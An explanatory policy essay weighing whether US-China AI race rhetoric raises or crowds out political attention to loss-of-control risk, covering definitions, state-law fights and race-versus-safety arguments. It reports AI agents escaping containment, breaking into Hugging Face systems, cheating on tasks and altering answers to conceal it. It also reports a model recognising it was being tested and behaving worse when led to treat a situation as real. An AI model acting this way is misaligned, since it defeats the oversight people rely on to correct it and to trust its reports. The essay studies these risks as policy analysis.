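# Does talk of a US-China AI race help or hurt attention to loss-of-control risks?

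## What rivalry framing and loss of control mean, and how attention can be judged

Rivalry framing means describing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a contest between the United States and China. American officials, legislators and technology companies have talked this way for years, usually to argue for faster building at home, for limits on the chips that China can buy, or against rules that would slow American developers. Loss of control is a separate concern that very capable AI systems could act outside human direction and that people could then be unable to correct or stop them. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this concern long ago, but senior politicians began discussing it only recently. Since about 2023, both subjects have appeared in the same hearings, reports and headlines, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how rivalry framing affects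 attention to loss of control.

Two complaints from 2026 illustrate the disagreement. In September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, objected that leading AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical fix, and then say they are locked in a race. In his account, the race is the reason they give for continuing. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, made nearly the opposite complaint about the AI company Anthropic. In June, Anthropic had warned that systems able to build their own successors might escape human control, and had urged its competitors to work towards a slowdown that everyone could verify. Goldstein agreed with the warning but objected that Anthropic's discussion of the remedy never used the word "China". He argued that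 a global pause is out of reach without Beijing.

A third group would say that people making either complaint lump together different kinds of talk about China. A senator who says "we must win" and one who says "neither country can risk losing control of AI" are both talking about the rivalry, but their listeners may well draw opposite lessons.

### What counts as loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of loss of control with the broadest international backing. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the project, and the published list includes China but not the United States. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must have both the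 capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created, defines loss of control less strictly in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. Under its definition, control is lost when people have no reliable way to steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down. The definition does not require this situation to last.

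An incident from July 2026 shows the difference between the two definitions. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Bengio told the Security Council that the agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. The UN panel concluded that a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all occurred together in a real system. The episode does not meet the stricter definition, because people stopped the agents. It would have met both if the agents had copied themselves to machines that nobody could trace. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty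 as reassurance.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses an even looser definition, under which control fails once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That includes an AI that is merely erratic, so almost any testimony about unreliable chatbots would count as political attention to loss of control. The UN panel's definition is probably the most useful for interpreting political speech, because legislators rarely specify whether control could be regained.

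Researchers also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, an AI system evades or opposes oversight. In the passive form, people hand over one important decision after another, partly because they trust the system and partly because competitors are doing the same. Competition is therefore one cause of passive loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues add that strategic pressure can push organisations to spend less on safeguards. Whether the race makes loss of control more likely is a different question from whether talk of a race changes how much attention people pay to it, since a country could race hard while discussing the danger constantly.

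Loss of control is easy to confuse with three related worries. The first is misuse, in which a person wants something harmful, such as a fraud or a biological weapon, and the AI obeys. The two can overlap, since somebody could deliberately instruct an AI to escape oversight. The second is an accident, or reliability failure, such as an AI inventing a legal precedent or a discount fare. The AI does its job badly, but it does nothing to prevent anyone from correcting it. The third is falling behind China, where the feared AI works perfectly and takes its orders from somebody in Beijing. This third confusion matters most in Washington, where "We cannot lose control of this technology" may refer to human control or to American control. An AI firmly controlled by the Chinese government would be a serious threat to American control, even though humans had not lost control of it.

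### How a frame works, and how an issue gets onto the agenda

The standard account of framing comes from *Framing* (1993), by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, so that a particular problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy stands out. The aspects a frame omits therefore shape its effect as much as those it includes.

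The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, is a very clear example of rivalry framing. The commissioners warned that unless the United States acted, it would probably lose its leadership in AI to China within a decade. In that warning, the problem is lost leadership, the cause is inaction and the remedy is speed. They also wrote that "delaying AI adoption will push all of the risk onto the next generation". Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes these passages and concludes that, on this view, the risk of AI is failing to be first. A critic selected those passages, however, and the commissioners also urged Washington to affirm that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment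 from Russia and China. Even this founding text of the rivalry framing therefore gave some attention to human control.

The race framing leaves out, among other things, the possibility that China is pursuing a different goal. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told the US House select committee on China that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Chan said they are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, but added that some Chinese companies do talk about AGI.

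Agenda-setting is about which issues get considered at all. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, 1972) compared what 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, named as the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign with the news available to them. The issues ranked almost identically in both. The study could not prove that the coverage had caused the voters' priorities, but it established the idea that coverage shapes what people think *about*, whatever they conclude. Later scholars applied the idea to governments, whose agenda is the short list of subjects that officials are seriously working on at a given time.

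Rivalry talk could affect attention to loss of control in two ways. It might push the subject off the agenda or onto it. Or it might leave the subject on the agenda but change its meaning, so that "AI could escape human control" becomes another reason to build advanced AI before China does.

### Mention, argument and action

Attention is hard to measure, and much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Attention can be judged at three levels: *mention*, where somebody names the risk; *argument*, where somebody uses it as a reason for or against a policy; and *action*, where money, staff, rules or agreements follow.

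Suppose a House subcommittee holds a hearing on chip smuggling. Nine of its fourteen members say in their opening statements that AI might one day escape human control, and two witnesses agree. Anyone counting words would rank this among the most safety-minded hearings of the year. But all the questions are about shipping routes and customs staff, and the resulting bill funds sixty export inspectors. The hearing scores high on mention, but zero on argument, because nobody used the danger to support or oppose anything, and zero on action, because the bill does nothing to address it.

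The case is harder if a member says instead that the inspectors are necessary because China, if it caught up, would build a system that nobody could control. This argument starts from loss of control but concludes with a trade measure. A reasonable test of whether the measure counts as action on the risk is whether it makes people more likely to be able to correct or stop a dangerous system, or at least provides time that somebody has committed to using for that purpose. Sixty inspectors without such a commitment would not meet this test.

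A government can also take steps that can help address loss of control while hardly mentioning it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to see how far it trailed American ones. That is a rivalry question, but a government with staff who can test AI systems could also have them test American systems for signs of evading oversight. Counting mentions of loss of control would miss this, and the same caution applies to counts in official documents such as the yearly reports of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC).

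### How the language spread

- 2017: China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Chan describes the plan as a programme for spreading AI through the economy. Many Americans read it as the starting gun of a race.
- 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence put the race into an official American report.
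- October 2022: The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. Rivalry now had the force of law.
- November 2023: Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England, those of the United States and China among them, issued the Bletchley Declaration. It named problems of control, along with misuse and cybersecurity, among the risks of the most advanced AI.
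- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company that hardly anyone had heard of, released a cheap and capable model. US technology shares lost $1 trillion in value, by the figure in Gul (2026), *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.
- 2026: Both kinds of language peaked together. In April the House China committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, as Bengio addressed the Security Council, a public call to slow AI obliged both governments to respond.

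### Why a rise in attention proves little

Judging whether rivalry talk helps or hurts attention to loss of control means comparing Washington as it is with a Washington where nobody talked that way, which nobody can observe. This counterfactual problem is severe here because rivalry talk and AI capability rose together. Anthropic reported in June 2026, in figures that Goldstein quotes, that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete alone was doubling roughly every four months. More capable systems make loss of control easier to believe in and AI more worth competing over, so talk of both would probably have increased after 2023 even if neither affected the other.

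The Chinese model Kimi K3 was released on July 16, 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened the same month. By August, members of Congress were demanding urgent action to understand the break-in and prevent another, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Someone who thinks rivalry sharpens attention could point to the Chinese release. The break-in is the simpler explanation, and a sceptic could add that Congress would have gone further if it hadn't been thinking about a Chinese competitor. The timing is consistent with all three explanations.

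Concern about loss of control might also lead people to talk about a US-China race. A person who becomes convinced that AI could overpower its makers will probably also conclude that it could decide a war, and may start talking about China for that reason.

Some kinds of evidence can show the effect of rivalry framing better than a trend line. DeepSeek's debut in January 2025 suddenly heightened the rivalry but revealed little about whether people can control AI, so a change in safety talk just afterwards would be useful evidence. So would the reasons officials gave for a decision, or a comparison of what one politician said about the same danger in two settings. Experiments that vary the wording people read can isolate the effect of a frame, but only on those readers, and policymakers may respond differently.

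### How large the American lead is

Much of the argument depends on how much room the United States has to slow down. By late 2026 its lead over China was substantial and growing. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives the December 8 standings in an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. American companies held all top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Part of the increase comes from a new scoring method, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks, where Chinese models do worse. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the top American score rose by 7 and the top Chinese score by 1.

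The US lead over China is probably eight or nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November. CAISI had found a lag of about eight months in the spring. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen.

Other figures from the same year make the lead look small. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. CAISI's results suggest that the estimates differ partly because a test that both sides have nearly mastered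 can't show much difference between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known public science test, against 96 for the best American model, but 44 against 78 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. The choice of tests changed DeepSeek's apparent lag from about two months, using the company's own selection, to eight.

Political debate tends to follow the more dramatic estimate of the American lead. In July, Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" that lead, citing results that included a coding test in which it beat the best American systems. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found the model significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. A legislator who had read only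 the Axios article would see any proposal to slow down as surrender, while one who believed the US had an eight-month lead could at least ask how many of those months the country might use to work on safeguards.

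## The case that rivalry language crowds out concern about control

Critics of rivalry framing have worried since 2017 that legislators will hear "slow down" as "surrender". In November of that year, four months after Beijing published its AI plan, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a short paper on what race talk might do. They treated the talk and the race itself as separate dangers, either of which could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They did not call the race imaginary, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead.

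By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), he wrote that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he argued, and the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. He added that people there increasingly use it "to justify progress at all costs", and that many of the most prominent stand to gain from the investment and looser rules that follow. In his view, the race to AGI that does exist is among mostly American companies.

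If he is right, Washington is neglecting a real danger because of a race that isn't happening. Critics have described at least five ways this could happen, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### A crowded agenda

Officials can work seriously on only a few subjects at once, and China takes up much of their attention. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article whose writer has also done research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, quotes two accounts of this. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that "who is winning?" is among the questions Washington officials ask them most often. Axios reporters who interviewed President Biden's senior officials in January 2025 found that every conversation "came back to China". The officials also had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the Axios account does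 not list loss of control among them. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

The claim that officials who focus on China stop thinking about AGI is probably the weakest part of the case. An official can focus on China because she fears what AGI could do. Transformer's own history of the 2022 chip controls includes Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked on the controls. Biden's officials also made AI companies report on the safety of their systems.

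### China as a veto

The critics are more convincing when they describe how people use China in arguments. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Invoking China can also help people block things they oppose.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, because each extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. Anyone who accepts this view no longer weighs a safety rule against the danger it addresses. The rule's supporters must first prove that it won't slow development, and few rules can meet that test because safety testing takes time.

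Opponents of California's SB 1047 used this argument in 2024. The bill would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he gave a different reason in his veto message, which was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. The veto therefore doesn't show how much the China argument influenced his decision.

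### The fight over state AI laws

A longer test began in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. This would have been a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The moratorium's supporters constantly invoked China, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that month, said that "the way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them", and contrasted this with European-style rules. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium important in the race. A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements for the moratorium used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

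Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the fullest version of this argument in testimony to a House subcommittee on May 21. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer (2025) said that European and Californian rules were burdening American developers and would undercut the effort to stay ahead of China. He quoted Brett Guthrie, the chair of the full committee, who wanted to "make sure that we win the battle against China" and warned against regulating as Europe or California does. Thierer rejected the objection that a moratorium would leave people unprotected, saying that existing law already covers AI harms through consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls and the courts. He did not raise the possibility of an AI system that people cannot correct or stop, which none of those remedies is designed to address.

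Most of his testimony did not depend on China. He complained that legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills in less than five months and that a small developer might face hundreds of conflicting definitions. He also pointed out that Congress had used moratoria before, as with internet taxes in 1998. These are ordinary arguments about regulation, and he made them sound urgent by bringing up China.

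The House passed the budget bill, including the moratorium, on May 22. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Senate vote is better evidence of lawmakers' views on the moratorium, because senators were voting on it alone while House members were also voting on taxes and spending. That vote was a heavy defeat for those who had cited China to defend the moratorium, but the opposition came mainly from people worried about children, consumers and the powers of the states, rather than loss of control.

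The White House then turned to an executive order against state AI laws, which President Trump signed in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the dispute moved towards the courts, with Colorado's law as the test case (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*).

Pre-emption returned to Congress in a very different form in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out the terms. The draft would override state laws on the development of AI models, but not on their use, for three years instead of ten. In exchange, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or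 injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. They would also have to explain how they handle the risk that a model they use internally might circumvent oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

That clause about circumventing oversight addresses loss of control. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for including the subject, but he and other safety advocates opposed its pre-emption of state laws. The draft would have replaced existing safety laws for the most capable models in California, New York and Illinois. Neither sponsor mentions China by name in the launch statements that Roll Call quotes. Obernolte spoke of making sure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan of meeting the threats "without smothering American innovation". Rivalry had become an argument for a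 single national set of rules rather than for having no rules.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three of its six sponsors were Democrats. In July, members took the audits and transparency reports out of the draft and introduced them as a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor. By the end of that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterm elections was about electricity bills, according to News From The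 States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive for now, with a federal standard possible later.

The people who used the China argument did not get their moratorium, and the three states kept their laws. Congress also did not require AI developers to do anything that would make loss of control less likely. The critics can fairly point to that inaction, but Congress may simply have been slow, since it left eleven AI bills waiting for a floor vote.

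### Who gets to decide

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival, which justifies unusual measures and changes who makes the decisions. The plainest example comes from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, when he ordered the military to build AI into its systems. In a statement that Arbel and Tokson quote, he called moving too slowly a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. A count of mentions would include this as attention to loss of control, because Hegseth used the researchers' term for the problem, but he raised it in order to dismiss it. A regulator might have asked how imperfect the alignment was, but a defence secretary's job is to stay ahead of adversaries, so he is likely to compare the risks as Hegseth did.

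Arbel and Tokson expect the same pressure to affect individual decisions, with commanders handing more and more of them to AI agents because the agents are faster. That would be a passive loss of control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the danger.

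Military funding and military language have both become more common in AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how race rhetoric grew from an occasional talking point into an established position supported by joint initiatives.

It is harder to show that people who think in military terms forget about control. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". That same year he wrote a paper with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and former Google chief Eric Schmidt that contains a stark warning about loss of control. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead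 than Red" and suggest that officials who thought this way about AI might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Wang evidently had not forgotten the danger, but the passage describes how officials could know about it and still decide to run the risk.

### What "safety" comes to mean

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on regulating AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, accused legislators like Sanders of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

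Bessent used the word "safety" to refer to a different danger, a foreign government with too much influence. The danger he described does not include an American AI system that nobody could shut down. The investor Marc Andreessen had made the same substitution in an essay against AI safety regulation, where he called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

Bessent's claim can be read reasonably, since whoever sets the global standard will affect how carefully people everywhere build AI, and Americans might set a stricter one than others would. But that depends on what the standard requires, and Bessent doesn't specify any requirements in that sentence. This kind of displacement is also easy to miss, because a count of how often officials say "AI safety" would go up.

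### A prophecy that the rival believes

Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that Verity Harding, Google DeepMind's first global head of policy, called the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Arbel and Tokson prefer the word "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. American officials announce a race and spend accordingly. Chinese officials see the spending, conclude that the United States wants to dominate them, and spend more themselves, which gives the Americans real evidence of the race they announced.

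Something similar happened with intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s. Leading American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead and could use its lead for blackmail or a first strike, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir. In fact, the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States built its arsenal anyway, and within about a decade the Soviet Union had built one to match.

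Race language may reduce attention to loss of control by weakening the people in Beijing who share the worry. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose opening line puts the United States in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single, second-hand remark, but it is unusually direct evidence because it concerns the effect of the plan's wording on Chinese safety advocates. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, though others disagree, but they fear that it may feel forced to if the American account of a race takes hold.

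### Critics who deny the race and critics who accept it

These writers agree more on the harm than on the facts. Arbel and Tokson, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, say "race" is the wrong word. They think an American lead is worth having, much like a lead in any other industry, but they see no finish line, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked when it released its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

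Abiri grants that AI raises real national security problems and asks whether deregulation solves them. He deliberately does not challenge the race metaphor. Deregulation would solve these problems only if a country's lead in AI lasts, rules substantially slow developers down, and going faster without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions, the first because the gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

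That evidence is weaker now because the American lead grew during 2026, but the critics' conclusion does not depend on it. A country gains little by giving up oversight for a lead that vanishes in months, and a country with a lasting lead has time for oversight. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge a harder case, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a small lead grows into a permanent one. They doubt this would happen because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. A reader who finds their doubts unconvincing has a much better reason both to call the contest a race and to fear losing control of the winning AI.

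Rendall and colleagues care less about the word "race" than about the conduct it encourages. They argue that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so racers will have less time for safety research and less reason to share what they learn. They also note that the US government has not consistently behaved like a racer, since it has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

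The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the power of technology companies, only partly supports this case. It objects that industry uses the arms race to escape regulation. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces the tactic to the mid-2010s and lists a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms among the targets. But its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that worries about existential risk have themselves "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate AI. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which the institute carries on its website, goes further. It argues that talk of an all-powerful machine makes governments want to build and control one, which feeds the competition and weakens the case for regulating industry. If that is right, drawing more attention to loss of control could increase the rivalry, and AI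 Now would not see that attention as a victory.

### Displacement, coincidence or excuse

The critics need to show that officials would have paid more attention to loss of control if they had talked less about China, but several facts make this hard to show.

The Biden and Trump administrations both described AI as a race. Biden's required AI companies to report on safety, and Trump's rescinded that requirement on its first day. Since both used rivalry talk, it cannot by itself explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that some of Trump's advisers did not believe in the danger. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who thinks AGI is far off has little reason to worry about controlling it, whatever he thinks about China.

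DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day that Trump revoked Biden's order, a week before it set off a fall in the markets. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 showed that the president was right to revoke the order because it "hamstrung American AI companies" without regard for whether China would do the same. But Trump had made that decision before the market shock that Sacks used to defend it.

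Other losses had nothing to do with China. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency set out to dismiss federal employees who were still on probation. Rendall and colleagues note that these included most of the government's AI staff, some of whom worked on safety. The AI staff were on probation because the government had hired them recently.

Companies also have a financial reason to cite China against rules that would cost them money, and they were doing so before loss of control was a political subject. At a 2018 Senate hearing prompted by a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, by Transformer's count, and used it to support requests ranging from data centres to looser copyright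 rules. Companies have also used the race to defend opposite policies. Anthropic says that winning requires keeping advanced chips away from China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If a company's position follows its business interests whichever way the race argument points, the argument may have little influence on that position.

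Most of the critics accept that companies have financial motives. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Abiri both say that the race story survives because it is useful to powerful people, and Rendall and colleagues think that some who tell it believe it while others may be inflating the threat. The critics reply that even an excuse can have effects. Arbel and Tokson argue that a race harms safety either by putting real pressure on AI companies or by giving them "a convenient alibi". Such an alibi is useful only if somebody accepts it. Companies could have told Congress that safety testing would reduce their profits, but they chose to talk about China because they expected legislators to find it more persuasive.

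This is a good reply, but it makes the question depend on whether audiences are persuaded, and they have not always been. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The Senate was not persuaded in 2025 either. The critics lack an example of a legislator or official who was inclined to support a rule against loss of control, heard the China argument and changed sides because of it.

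They could answer that such people would be invisible. Arbel and Tokson say that slowing the most advanced development or agreeing on limits with other countries becomes inconceivable when the only question is who wins the race. If so, the damage consists of bills that nobody drafted, which won't appear in voting records. This may well be true of international agreements, which few members of Congress have tried to write. It is less plausible for domestic rules, since the clause on AI systems that circumvent oversight came from a bipartisan group in the summer of 2026, when talk of rivalry with China was about as loud as it had ever been.

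## The case that rivalry language raises the urgency

Some of the people who talk most about staying ahead of China are also among those most worried about losing control of AI, and they think talking about the rivalry draws attention to that risk. An official who hears only that a future AI might escape human control can dismiss the warning as science fiction. If she also hears that the same AI could determine who wins a war, she has a reason to learn how it works, and may discover that its makers are not sure they can control it.

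Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of this view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy modelled on nuclear deterrence. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published essays taking a similar view in the first half of 2026. Between them, these writers make four claims that can be accepted or rejected separately: rivalry convinces officials that very powerful AI is near, it brings in security agencies with money and technical skill, measures aimed at China make loss of control less likely, and a large American lead would allow more time for caution.

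### Believing that powerful AI is near

Officials won't worry about loss of control unless they believe that AI may soon outperform people at most intellectual work, and military comparisons can help convey that. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

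Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. He says a national security adviser should worry first about whether this new country has hostile intentions, and then about misuse by terrorists, seizure of power by a dictator and economic disruption. The thought experiment is clever because security advisers already ask whether a new power is hostile, so they can reach the problem of control without first accepting a theory about how machines think.

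Rivalry talk does not always have this effect, though. Sriram Krishnan, the Trump adviser who dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, worked for an administration that talked constantly about beating China. Someone can want American companies to outsell Chinese ones without expecting either to build an AI that could escape human control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei complains that people tend to treat AI as an instrument of trade policy, for spreading American technology around the world, when they should compare it to nuclear weapons.

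He also attributes much of policymakers' greater openness to action to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed governments, and to a public backlash against unregulated AI. Neither required a Chinese competitor. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, does connect the model to rivalry, pointing out that if a Chinese company had built it first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it. That argument may have made some officials listen harder, but it was about a real model, and it is hard to say how much the mention of China added.

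The belief in AGI that makes officials worry about control also makes them reluctant to slow down. Aschenbrenner admits that if both governments believed in AGI strongly enough to take its dangers seriously, they would also see that military and economic supremacy was at stake. He therefore considers a safety treaty "fanciful", at least early on, since either country could break out of it and a lead of a few months might be decisive.

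### What security agencies would bring

Aschenbrenner wants Washington to treat AGI as a national security matter, which would mean securing the AI companies against spies, building the largest computing clusters in the United States and having the companies work with the military and intelligence agencies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also call national security the most effective lens for viewing AI. They list uncontrolled AI as a threat to the nation alongside rival states and terrorists, and describe it as a "wicked" problem, meaning one that no single technical fix will settle. People would have to keep updating safeguards while AI systems rapidly designed their successors, and keep attacking those systems to find unforeseen dangers.

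Security agencies could be very helpful in this work because they are used to suspecting deception and have large budgets. A counterintelligence officer expects that an agent may behave well only while someone is watching, and AI testers have a similar problem. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release checks. When Anthropic researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it would treat the situation as real, its behaviour got worse.

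The objection is that they would suspect the wrong party. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 reply, draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why governments failed to eliminate threats to human survival in the twentieth century. Sears blamed the habit of treating them as threats to one nation, which leads to military force and deterrence, rather than to humanity. On this account, Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the dangerous world he claims only to describe.

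The testing that Anthropic cites gives this worry some support. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. As of 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results. The compliance gap is alarming, but it concerns misuse, not loss of control. An agency that has to compare Chinese models with American ones will naturally look for ways the Chinese models are worse, and that job doesn't require it to ask whether an American model would resist being shut down.

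In his June essay, Amodei proposes that outside experts test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers, one of them loss of control, and that the government be able to block a model that fails. Companies would also have to report serious incidents promptly. This is the most direct proposal against loss of control from this group of writers, but his case for it does not depend on China. He justifies the rules by comparing AI to aeroplanes, cars and medicines, which regulators test because they can kill people. China comes up much later, in the part of the essay on geopolitics, where he wants democracies to coordinate these rules and deny chips to adversaries.

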